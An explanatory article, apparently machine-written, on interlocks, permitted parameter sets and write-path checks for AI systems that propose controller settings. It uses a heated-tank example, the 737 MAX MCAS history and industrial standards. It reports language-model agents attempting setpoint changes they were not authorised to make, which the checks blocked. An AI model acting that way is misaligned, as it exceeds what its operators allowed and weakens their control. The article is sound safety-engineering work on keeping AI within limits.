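# Safety interlocks and fixed limits on changes that AI proposes to control systems

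## How a control system is built and where an AI's proposal enters it

A control system keeps a physical quantity, such as the temperature of a tank or the pressure in a pipeline, near a chosen value as conditions change. Engineers retune these systems as equipment wears and products change, and AI systems now propose some of the new settings. A safety interlock is a mechanism that blocks an action, or forces a safe one, whenever a stated condition holds. With interlocks and limits that no AI can edit, a plant can use these proposals without relying on every one being right.

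### The feedback loop

Engineers call the physical equipment the plant, whether it is a small vessel or a particle accelerator. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the control loop around it in a 2023 guide to securing industrial control equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a heater, carries out the command. The sensor then measures how the plant responds, and the cycle repeats, which is called feedback. An oven on a timer has no feedback, so it applies the same heat whether its door is open or shut.

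Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control for students as actively using a plant's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their setpoints. The definition includes disturbances because they are usually the reason a plant needs a controller. If nothing ever disturbed a heated tank, an engineer could calculate the right heater power once and never change it.

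In a factory, the controller is often a program in a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Part of that program is commonly a state machine, a finite list of operating modes with rules for switching between them. For a heated tank, the modes might be idle, heating and tripped. An interlock could keep the tank in idle while it is empty. A trip automatically moves the system to a safe state when a measured value crosses a preset trip value. For the tank, the safe state is having the heater off.

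### A heated tank

Take a tank of liquid with an electric heater, in a room at 20 °C. Its temperature T, in °C, obeys

600 dT/dt = −(T − 20) + 120u

where t is time in seconds and u is the heater fraction, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). The first term on the right is heat loss, which grows as the tank gets hotter than the room. The second is the heater. The 600 is a time constant: after a change of power the tank covers about 63% of the distance to its new temperature in 600 seconds. The thermometer reads 30 s late, so its reading is y(t) = T(t − 30). The setpoint is 70 °C, and the vessel must never exceed 95 °C.

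Setting dT/dt to zero gives the temperature at which the tank settles for a constant heater fraction u, T = 20 + 120u. Holding 70 °C therefore takes u ≈ 0.42. Under any constant fraction above 0.625, the tank ends up above the 95 °C limit, and at full power it would settle at 140 °C. If the heater goes to full power when the tank is at 70 °C, the tank reaches 95 °C in about 265 seconds, when the lagging thermometer still shows 92.7 °C.

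The usual controller for such a tank is proportional-integral (PI) control:

u(t) = K [ e(t) + (1/Tᵢ) ∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds ],  with e(t) = 70 − y(t)

Here e is the error, K is the gain (heater fraction per °C of error) and Tᵢ is the integral time in seconds. The program replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The proportional term reacts to the present error. On its own it leaves the tank too cold, because zero error would mean zero heat. With K = 0.05, the temperature would settle near 63 °C. The integral term adds up past error and keeps raising the power until the error is gone. Many industrial controllers add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The three terms together make up PID control.

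With K = 0.05, Tᵢ = 600 s and the integral starting from zero, a tank that starts at 20 °C peaks near 75 °C and then drifts back to 70 °C. If only the integral time, Tᵢ, is reduced to 60 s, the integral keeps growing during warm-up even though the heater is already at full power. It becomes so large that the controller holds full power for roughly another six minutes after the liquid passes 70 °C, and the temperature exceeds the limit, peaking at about 103 °C. This effect is called integral windup. The retuned loop would still pass a test of stability alone, because small disturbances die away. Skogestad lists the remedy, anti-windup, among the standard elements of industrial control. Anti-windup is part of the controller's program, so changing K and Tᵢ can't add it to a controller built without it.

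### Layers and their time scales

A control system rarely has only one loop. According to Skogestad, practically all large plants divide control into layers, and each layer calculates the setpoints that the layer below it must follow. This works because the layers run at different speeds, so a slow layer can operate as if the faster one below it had already settled, with only a small loss of performance.

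The bottom layer, separate from the rest, is independent protection. It has its own sensors and switches, which shut the plant down and take no part in ordinary control. It may do nothing for years and must then act faster than the hazard develops, which for the tank means within a few minutes.

The regulatory layer is above it and consists mostly of PID loops like the tank's. This layer carries out decisions on the equipment within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). NIST gives a range of milliseconds to minutes for the cycle times of control loops in general.

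The supervisory layer adjusts the setpoints of the regulatory loops, typically every few minutes. Its standard tool in refineries is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to plan several moves ahead. Some plants have an optimisation layer above this, which chooses production targets for economic reasons. *Machine Learning for Process Control* puts the period of this layer at hours to a few days. *Combination of Site-Wide and Real-Time Optimization for the Control of Systems* (2024), which covers plants that make hydrogen by electrolysis, puts real-time optimisation at minutes to hours and assigns the longer periods to site-wide planning. According to Skogestad, most industrial plants have no automatic optimisation layer, and people often make those decisions by hand. An AI that proposes setpoints therefore often takes over work that an operator did at a screen.

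### Where AI systems propose changes

An AI proposal is furthest from the running plant when it is a design made offline. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of tuning a controller with a language model. In the out-of-the-loop form, the model proposes gains from a written description of the plant, and a person or a simulation judges the result. In the survey's example, DeepSeek-R1 received the equation of a plant and a request for a response that rises in under one second and overshoots its setpoint by less than 20%. It returned three PID gains. In simulation, the response was fast enough and overshot by about 20%, right at the requested limit.

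In the in-the-loop form, a separate program measures how the controlled system responded and returns the measurements to the model along with the current gains. The model then proposes new gains, and the cycle repeats until the response is good enough. The loop need not contain a physical plant. In ControlAgent, the survey's main example, a Python program computes the response. ControlAgent succeeded on up to 100% of the simpler stable test plants, but it handles only linear plants whose behaviour does not change over time. The heated tank does not qualify because its heater has a maximum power, which is also what causes the windup.

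Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, tested the in-the-loop form on simulated processes, half of which, like the tank, had a single lag plus a delay. They accepted a set of gains only if the output settled within 5% of the setpoint, overshot by less than 15% and ended with an error below 1%. Two large general-purpose models, which could correct themselves after a failure, eventually succeeded in 75 to 89% of cases. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task succeeded in 94% on its first attempt. These are good results for a tuning assistant, but the general-purpose models still left at least one case in ten without acceptable gains, so a person or a program has to test each proposal before a plant runs on it.

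Other methods tune the controller between runs on real equipment. The most established is Bayesian optimisation, which treats the whole control loop as a box with a few adjustable numbers going in and one performance score coming out. After each experiment, it updates a statistical model of how the score depends on the numbers, including how uncertain that dependence is, and uses the model to choose the next trial. It needs few experiments and no knowledge of the controller's inner workings, so it can even tune a manufacturer's proprietary controller. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that used it on hardware. The controller's form stays fixed throughout, and the search usually covers only a few to several tens of numbers, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026).

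Bayesian optimisation learns by trying new settings, and a bad setting can damage an accelerator. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) warn that standard versions can make large, abrupt changes that are potentially unsafe. They began with Bayesian optimisation and then switched to extremum seeking, which suits local improvement and following slow drift. On the real accelerator at Los Alamos, the combination cut beam losses at the end of the machine by about 25%. In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the TRIUMF laboratory in Vancouver in which a physics model computes the focusing of the beam and Bayesian optimisation adjusts only the steering. The adjustments are subject to bounds on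 each device, limits on how fast a setting may change, and interlocks on beam loss. Separating focusing from steering reduced the number of trials by a factor of four to six compared with a search over both, and the researchers found the safeguards easier to enforce with fewer settings for the optimiser to adjust.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each condition of the plant, is used at several levels of a control system. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) describe its use in running batch processes, tuning PID loops in the regulatory layer and scheduling setpoints above them. It is attractive partly because classical tuning rules need reworking whenever the plant changes (*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*,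 2026). The learned program's freedom varies widely. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), it adjusts the numbers in a fixed operating recipe and its PID controllers, within a range that experts have certified. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses a real installation where the program has far fewer choices: it can set each heating or cooling unit only to off or to one of two preset temperatures. This restriction made operation steadier but left less room for optimisation.

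Language-model agents that write setpoints while the plant runs are the newest arrangement. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave such agents write access to a real air-drying plant under PLC control. A script prompted the agent every ten minutes, and in each run the agent could change one setpoint, for example a humidity setpoint between 3% and 7%. The agents brought the plant into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. During the runs, a program that checked commands before they reached the PLC rejected 25 of the agents' 61 commands, 15 of them for trying to change a setpoint that was off limits in that run. Joo and Kim had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they could change, so the count is a poor guide to how often a well-briefed agent would attempt a forbidden change.

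Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested an agent that proposed two purity setpoints every five minutes for a simulated distillation column and had no access to its actuators. In its best region, the agent accumulated little more than a third as much error as a well-tuned model predictive controller (MPC) when moving the column to a new target away from its normal operating point. Its error was about ten times the MPC's when holding a target against disturbances. Rosenthal recommends leaving local regulation to MPC and using the agent, behind a safety check, where targets need re-planning. The result comes from one simulated column and mainly one model, but it fits the general pattern of a slow supervisor over a fast control loop.

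Du and Chan (2026) organise their survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, around that pattern. A language model takes seconds to minutes to answer, while a fast inner loop may need a command every few milliseconds. The model therefore sets values such as references, gains or constraints, and the inner-loop controller holds them constant until new ones arrive. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps using the old values. Du and Chan argue that the more tightly a model is coupled to the inner loop, the weaker the guarantees an engineer can give. Even for the supervisory arrangement, they offer a template for a stability argument rather than a theorem, and they call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

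For the tank, all of these methods work by entering new values in a short list of numbers. The 600, the 20, the 120 and the 30-second delay are facts about the equipment and its surroundings, so editing a program can't change them. The gain, the integral time and the 70 °C setpoint are settings that a program can overwrite instantly. A program can also overwrite the 95 °C limit if it is stored in the same computer with the same access. Which of these numbers may an AI revise, and what stops it from revising the others?

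## Parameters, controller structure and safety limits as three kinds of change

The rule by which a controller turns measurements into commands is its control law. Engineers write it in general form as

u = k(x; θ)

where x is what the controller knows about the plant, u is the command to the actuator, and θ (theta) is a list of numbers that the rule uses. For the tank, x contains the late thermometer reading and the accumulated error. The list θ contains the gain K, the integral time Tᵢ and the setpoint, and k is the PI formula with its cut-offs at 0 and 1.

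A person or an AI can change this system in three ways:

- A parameter change puts a new θ into the same k. The new values must lie in a permitted set, Θ, which might allow gains between 0.02 and 0.1.
- A structural change replaces k. Adding anti-windup, adding a derivative term or reading a different thermometer all do this.
- A limit change moves a safety limit, or a trip value that protects it. For the tank, that means the 95 °C, or the temperature at which a separate switch cuts the power.

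Limit changes are the hardest to notice, because the 95 °C limit appears in neither k nor θ and the tank behaves exactly as before in normal operation. Suppose the separate switch cuts the heater at 90 °C. At full power, the switch has about 63 seconds to act before the tank reaches 95 °C. If someone moves the trip value to 94 °C, it has about 13 seconds. With a thermometer that reads 30 seconds late, the tank would already be at 96 °C when the reading reached 94 °C.

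### How far a wrong parameter can move the command

Du and Chan use the form u = k(x; θ) to describe a language model's influence on a plant. The model returns θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the model's error. Suppose that k is Lipschitz in θ, which means that the command never changes by more than a fixed multiple L of the change in the parameters. Then

‖Δu‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖

and the plant experiences the model's error as a disturbance of limited size. Control theory has tools for that. If the loop is input-to-state stable, meaning that limited disturbances cause only limited deviations, the plant stays within some distance of its target, and the distance grows with the error.

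The value of L depends on which parameters Θ allows. When the tank rests at 70 °C with K = 0.05 and Tᵢ = 600 s, its accumulated error is 5,000 °C·s, and an error of one second in Tᵢ changes the heater fraction by about 0.0007. At Tᵢ = 60 s, with the same accumulated error, it changes the fraction by about 0.07. L grows without limit as Tᵢ approaches zero, so the bound holds only if Θ sets a positive minimum for Tᵢ.

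Du and Chan also assume only that large errors are unlikely, and they allow for a heavy tail, in which very large errors are rare but not negligible. If a program rejects every value outside Θ, no accepted error can be larger than the width of Θ. This limits how far an error can move the command, but it doesn't guarantee that the tank stays below 95 °C. The cut-offs already prevent any error from changing the heater fraction by more than 1, and a heater stuck at full power still overheats the tank.

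### AI that redesigns the controller

Tuning cannot fix some faults, such as the lasting error under purely proportional control, and these need a change to the controller's structure. *GenControl* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that makes such changes automatically. Each candidate controller is a pair {S, θ}, where S is the structure and θ is the set of parameters. A language model chooses S, then a conventional search method, particle swarm optimisation, looks for the best θ for that structure, and a simulation scores the result. The language model receives the score and a description of any remaining faults. If tuning has not fixed them, it edits the structure, for example by adding an integral term to remove a lasting error.

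The case study is a boost converter, a circuit that raises 50 V to 100 V, with a load that changes suddenly between 50 and 100 ohms. The output had to overshoot by less than 5% and settle within 2% of the target. The initial design was a sliding-mode controller, which holds the circuit on a chosen path by switching its command abruptly, but this made the control signal chatter. The language model added a boundary layer, which replaces the abrupt switch with a gentler slope near the path, and an adaptive law, which adjusts part of the controller while it runs. The revised controller met both requirements. The abstract mentions hardware experiments, but the case study gives only simulation results.

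The redesigned controller has parameters that the old one lacked, such as the width of the boundary layer, so Cui and colleagues give every structure its own parameter space. Engineers can't carry over an approved range of gains from the old controller to the new one, even where a parameter keeps its name. The adaptive law also revises the controller continuously, without a proposal, so engineers would have to build limits into the law itself. Cui and colleagues leave formal verification to future work and call it crucial for industrial use.

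In *LEMCA*, Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman (2026) let a language model redesign the logic that switches a robot between operating modes. The design is a state machine written as a short program that lists the modes, the sensors and computing effort each mode uses, the rules for switching between modes and the starting mode. The language model edits the program, a simulation evaluates it, and an evolutionary search keeps the better designs. The aim is to use as little sensing and computing as possible while still reaching a required level of performance. In most of the simulated tasks, the designs used at least 20% less sensing and computing than suitable single-mode controllers, and in a navigation task among moving obstacles they used a tenth as much. In a task of catching a ball in a cup, the chosen design switched the sensors off after the catch.

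Switching off an idle sensor saves energy, but a plant's protection may depend on that sensor. LEMCA's constraint would not necessarily prevent the loss of that protection, because it sets a minimum for performance across many runs. In the navigation task, for instance, the researchers scored designs by their collision rate and required success in at least 80% of runs, whereas a safety limit must hold in every run. If a similar tool could edit the tank's state machine, it could delete the rule that leads from heating to tripped, and the shorter program would score just as well in simulations where the tank never overheated.

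Both systems work offline, which suits structural proposals. Du and Chan place such systems in a design-time category, where a language model produces a design and engineers verify it by established methods before it reaches the plant. They find that this category offers the strongest guarantees.

### A test for what an AI may revise

The label "parameter" can't settle what an AI may change, because a single number can disable a controller. A better test uses the safety argument, the chain of reasoning and evidence from which engineers conclude that a plant will stay within its safety limits. An AI may revise a quantity freely only if that argument holds for every value in the permitted range. For the tank, the condition is

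T(t) ≤ 95 °C at all times t, for every θ in Θ and every disturbance in D

where D is the set of disturbances that the argument covers, such as a warmer room.

"Every θ" means every combination of values, so a separate range for each parameter may not be enough. The tank's loop is stable with K = 0.22 and Tᵢ = 600 s, and also with K = 0.05 and Tᵢ = 60 s. With K = 0.22 and Tᵢ = 60 s, it is unstable, and the temperature swings grow until the heater reaches its cut-offs. The order and timing of changes also matter, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a loop unstable. The permitted set therefore has to cover combinations, and the argument has to include a limit on how often the values may change.

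The answer for a given parameter also depends on the protection around the controller. Suppose the argument is that a separate switch cuts the heater within a minute of the tank reaching 90 °C. This works even if the controller demands full power forever, so it seems to cover any K, Tᵢ and setpoint, but it also assumes something about how often the switch has to act. With Tᵢ = 60 s, the switch would trip at every cold start. If it fails at random one time in a hundred, one trip a year leads to an unprotected overheating about once a century, while one cold start a day leads to three or four a year. A parameter can therefore pass the test on temperature but still fail because it causes too many trips.

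Four hard cases show why the range needs as much care as the list of parameters.

A gain of zero disconnects the loop, and the effect depends on how the controller computes its output. The tank's formula gives a heater fraction of zero, and the tank cools safely. Many industrial controllers, however, compute only the change to add to the last command, so a gain of zero freezes the heater at its present power. If this happens at the start of a warm-up, the heater stays at full power and the tank passes 95 °C about ten minutes after starting cold. The permitted range for the gain therefore has to exclude zero unless the safety argument covers a disconnected loop.

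Reversing the sign of the gain makes the controller amplify errors instead of correcting them. Suppose the tank is steady at 70 °C and someone changes K from 0.05 to −0.05, while the controller carries over its current heater power to avoid a jump. If the reading then drifts slightly above 70, the controller adds heat, which raises the reading further, until the heater reaches full power. If the reading drifts slightly below 70, the controller keeps reducing heat and the tank goes cold. A check that limits only the magnitude of the gain would allow this change, because 0.05 and −0.05 have the same magnitude.

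The sampling period, the time between two runs of the controller program, affects control even though it looks like a computer setting. Suppose the program runs every 10 seconds and adds ten times the error to the integral on each run. If someone shortens the period to 1 second without changing the factor of ten, the integral grows ten times too fast. The effect is the same as cutting Tᵢ to 60 s, and windup again takes the tank past its limit. A very long period is also dangerous, because the program can't adjust the heater between runs. If one run leaves the heater at full power with the tank at 70 °C and the next run is five minutes later, the tank will have passed 97 °C by then.

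A filter that smooths the thermometer signal is part of the controller, and an AI could reasonably propose more smoothing to steady the heater. If the trip uses the same filtered signal, more smoothing also delays the trip, so the filter must satisfy the trip's safety argument too. Giving the trip its own sensor avoids this.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers can fail this test without any AI. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

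*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the change through Boeing's documents. Boeing's July 2015 requirements let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. MCAS was meant for higher speeds and could act only when both the G-force and the angle of attack exceeded set values. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In the requirements of 30 March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the official Indonesian accident report gives the same two figures, and the Indonesian investigators concluded that with the higher limit MCAS moved the stabiliser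 much further than the original safety assessment had specified.

The redesign combined all three kinds of change. The new low-speed values were formally parameters, since Boeing entered them in a lookup table. The 0.6-degree figure was a limit on what the software could do by itself, and the hazard assessment relied on it. Boeing also removed the G-force condition, as Daniels (2020), a software-safety specialist, noted in a mailing-list post. This changed the controller's structure, because a single angle-of-attack sensor could then set off MCAS.

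The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. The team saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of the requirements. Boeing had analysed failures using that revision, whose table held only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

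Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds required no new assessment. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reported that an FAA spokesman gave a similar explanation and added that low-speed flight often needs larger control movements. This reasonably explains why the new limit was larger, since a control surface has less effect at low speed, but it doesn't establish what would happen if a faulty sensor commanded the full larger movement.

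Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the safety argument depend on the pilot. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and the design assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds. Under the old limit, an unwanted movement would end by itself after a little over 2 seconds, before the pilot had to act, but under the new one it would continue for more than 9 seconds unless the pilot intervened. Boeing had tested an unwanted activation in the simulator only up to 0.6 degrees, and it judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one because the crew would correct each one.

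In October 2018 and March 2019, erroneous sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, found that the crews did not respond as Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed. The larger limit was one cause among several. The FAA's summary of its later review (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

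Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and other regulators of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded function in test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the expansion. Both accounts can be true, because people at the regulator can hear of a change without anyone redoing the analysis that it invalidates.

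### How rules decide which changes need a new assessment

In aviation, the US Changed Product Rule already covered such cases. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must assess the changed areas and any areas that the change affects, but may leave the rest alone. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate, self-contained changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects or interactions between systems. Members of the team recommended that manufacturers assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew. The same problem could arise with an AI that retunes a plant every week. Each change might be too small to affect anything else, but fifty together could move the plant into conditions that no one has analysed.

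IEC 61508 is the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. IEC 61511 covers the safety instrumented system, meaning the sensors, logic and actuators of the independent protection layer. Before anyone modifies that system, the plant's owner must analyse how the change would affect safety and authorise the change. If the change affects safety, the owner must return to the earliest stage of the safety work that it touches and repeat the work from there. Replacing a part with an identical one is exempt.

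A trip value is only one number, but IEC 61511 requires the owner to record it in the written safety requirements. Changing the tank's trip value from 90 to 94 °C therefore means reviewing those requirements. Changing the gain K in the ordinary controller does not, as long as the safety analysis doesn't depend on K. If the analysis assumes that the trip will act less than once a year, and a new gain causes weekly trips, that assumption is no longer true and the owner needs to revisit the analysis.

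The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and explicitly covers machines that learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must also stay within its defined task and movement space. This is close to the test for the tank, because a setting may be changed only where no permitted value creates a hazard.

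The regulation also covers substantial modifications, which can be physical or digital. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires new protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to state in advance which settings an AI may change and by how much.

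The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for approving changes to medical devices in advance, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs the usual review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Because the FDA also approves the tests that each new version must pass, a plan can cover more than a range of values. This suits a retrained neural network, whose millions of weights have no meaningful individual limits.

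Standards for AI in safety systems are less settled. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes methods but sets no requirements, and work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has followed. The report classifies AI partly by its connection to the safety function. One group covers AI that is outside the safety function but can influence it indirectly, and another covers AI that is separated well enough to rule out such influence. An AI that tunes the tank's shared filter would fall in the first group. Giving the trip its own sensor would help to move the AI into the second.

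CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in Australia and elsewhere published joint principles in December 2025 for using AI with the computers that run physical equipment. The principles are not legally binding. The agencies want people to remain responsible for plant safety and warn against using language models to make safety decisions.

### The objection that structure can be written as parameters

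The line between parameters and structure is arguably arbitrary. A programmer can write one large formula containing every term a controller might need, each multiplied by a weight. A weight of zero removes its term, so choosing the weights also chooses the structure. Du and Chan's θ can include the number of an operating mode and the strengths of the links in a network of machines, so a language model that sets θ could change which machines influence each other. Krishna and colleagues also crossed this line when they rewrote structures that a language model had found for one task as templates with adjustable numbers. Bayesian optimisation then tuned the templates and found designs that scored slightly better, after about 100 evaluations.

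The test applies regardless of notation. A controller's structure can be written into θ, as the objection says, but this makes Θ larger, and the safety argument then has to hold for the whole larger set. Suppose the tank's controller has a setting for its input channel, where 1 means the tank thermometer and 2 means a thermometer in the room. On channel 2 the reading stays at 20 °C, the error never shrinks, and the heater runs at full power until the tank passes 95 °C. The setting is a single digit in a list of parameters, but without a separate trip it fails the test. The Lipschitz bound doesn't help either, because the setting can't change from 1 to 2 in small steps.

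Engineers can also move the line in the other direction and let the AI change more. If the separate switch protects the tank whatever the heater command, the temperature argument covers every possible k, and the main remaining question is how often the switch has to act. If they can keep that rate acceptable, engineers could let an AI rewrite the whole controller. They could also accept a new structure that comes with its own proof of safety, if a program can check the proof. How much an AI may revise thus depends on how much the engineers have protected or proved.

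Neither method justifies letting an AI raise the safety limit. The safety argument has to show that the tank stays below 95 °C. Any argument that shows this also shows that the tank stays below 100 °C, so a program that checked only the argument would always accept the higher limit. The 95 °C limit was chosen because of the vessel and its contents, and the control law contains no information about either. A proposal to raise the limit needs evidence about the vessel and a decision from someone responsible for the vessel.

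## Checking a proposed value before it is written to the controller

A permitted set protects a plant only if a program checks each proposed value against it before the controller uses that value. The program must be on the write path, the route by which new values reach the controller. Joo and Kim built such a program for the air-drying plant where language-model agents adjusted setpoints, and its sequence of checks would suit many other plants.

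### The sequence of checks

When an agent at the air-drying plant sends a command, the program works through these steps:

1. Check that the setpoint is on the list that the agent may change in this run.
2. Check that the value lies within the permitted range.
3. Check that no person has written to the plant recently.
4. Apply the rules that the plant's software has for automated changes: absolute limits, a maximum step, limits on the hourly and the cumulative change, and a waiting time between changes.
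5. Write the value, read it back and log the command.

If a check fails, the program rejects the command and logs the refusal.

For the tank, suppose an operator has chosen a setpoint of 70 °C and lets an AI adjust it. The check might require each new value to be between 60 and 80 °C, within 6 °C of the operator's value, and within 2 °C of the current setpoint. It might also limit change to 4 °C per hour and require at least ten minutes between changes.

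A list of permitted parameters is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because new parameters stay off limits until an engineer lists them. Most of the refusals at the air-drying plant came from this check, including 11 for attempts to change the chilled-water setpoint. The plant's documentation advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature, so the agents had a reason to try it. The check blocked changes that might have been sensible but that nobody had authorised for that run.

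The wording of a range check determines whether it catches "not a number", a special value that computers produce from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so a program that rejects setpoints below 60 or above 80 would accept it. A program that accepts only setpoints of at least 60 and at most 80 would reject it.

The check for recent human action keeps the AI from undoing a change that an operator has just made, perhaps in response to a fault that no sensor shows. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, goes further. It recommends that an agent have exclusive control of the equipment while it acts, that an operator be able to override the agent immediately, and that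 software reject new commands to equipment that is already busy. No person wrote values to the air-drying plant's controller during Joo and Kim's runs, so those runs don't show how well their version of the check for recent human action works.

A step limit restricts how strongly a single change can affect the plant. With K = 0.05, raising the tank's setpoint by 2 °C immediately adds 0.1 to the heater fraction, while raising it by 10 °C adds 0.5. But small steps can add up. The setpoint could go from 70 to 80 °C in 40 minutes, at one 2 °C step every ten minutes, without breaking the step limit, the range or the waiting time. The hourly limit slows this down, and the cumulative limit stops it at 76 °C until a person decides whether to go on. The program has to measure the cumulative change from a value that a person chose, because measuring from the last accepted value would reset the total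 after each change.

The wait gives the plant time to respond. The tank's thermometer shows no effect for 30 seconds after a change, so an AI that checked too early might propose a second change for the same purpose. With K = 0.05 and Tᵢ = 600 s, the tank settles within about five minutes of a small setpoint change, so a ten-minute wait is more than enough.

Such limits can also interfere with the task. In one of Joo and Kim's tasks, the agent had to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success. Each extra degree on the supply-air setpoint warmed the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and did so slowly, with a time constant near three hours. The cumulative limit of 3 °C therefore allowed a rise of about 0.5 °C, enough for success but short of the stated goal. This limit caused nine refusals, and one run ended after five in a row because the agent kept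 asking for more. An engineer can avoid much of this by working out beforehand how far the plant will move within the limits.

### Limits for the tank's gain and integral time

The setpoint range can come from experience with the product, but a range for the gain needs a calculation. Suppose the tank has proportional control alone. The thermometer reads late and the tank responds slowly, so the controller's corrections are always behind. If they lag by half a cycle, they add heat when the tank is already too warm. For a temperature swing of frequency ω, in radians per second, this happens when

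30ω + arctan(600ω) = π

The first term comes from the thermometer's delay and the second from the tank's time constant. The solution is ω ≈ 0.0534, or one swing every 118 seconds. At that frequency, a swing of 1 in the heater fraction moves the temperature by only

120 / √(1 + (600ω)²) ≈ 3.74 °C

At a gain of 1/3.74 ≈ 0.267 per °C, the controller turns those 3.74 °C back into a heater swing of 1, so the swing sustains itself, and at higher gains it grows.

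Capping the gain at 0.13 leaves a margin of a factor of two, which is needed because the real tank won't match the equation exactly. At that gain, the loop would still be stable, though only just, if the thermometer's delay doubled to 60 seconds.

The integral term adds a further lag, because it responds to past errors, and the lag grows as Tᵢ gets shorter. Repeating the calculation with the integral term included gives these limits:

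| Integral time Tᵢ | Gain above which the loop is unstable |
|---|---|
| No integral term | 0.267 |
| 300 s | 0.256 |
| 120 s | 0.235 |
| 60 s | 0.189 |
| 30 s | 0.060 |

Checking each setting against its own range can let through an unstable combination. Suppose an engineer finds the loop stable with a gain of 0.13 and an integral time of 300 s, and also with a gain of 0.02 and an integral time of 30 s. If the engineer then permits any gain from 0.02 to 0.13 and any integral time from 30 to 600 s, the check will accept a gain of 0.13 with an integral time of 30 s. That gain is more than twice the stability limit for that integral time.

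Separate ranges can be made safe if they are narrow enough. Keeping the minimum of 30 s would mean capping the gain at about 0.03, and keeping the cap of 0.13 would mean raising the minimum integral time to about 130 s. Either choice rules out settings that work well. To keep them, the permitted set has to be joint, meaning that it consists of permitted pairs. For the tank, a simple joint rule is

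0.02 ≤ K ≤ 0.13,  30 ≤ Tᵢ ≤ 600,  K ≤ 0.001 Tᵢ

This check accepts the engineer's two stable pairs and rejects the unstable one. For each integral time, the unstable gain is at least 1.8 times any permitted gain.

The rule checks only stability, so it accepts K = 0.05 with Tᵢ = 60 s, even though integral windup with these settings takes the tank to 103 °C after a cold start. Rejecting these settings requires either another rule for cold starts or a trial of the proposal on a simulated plant.

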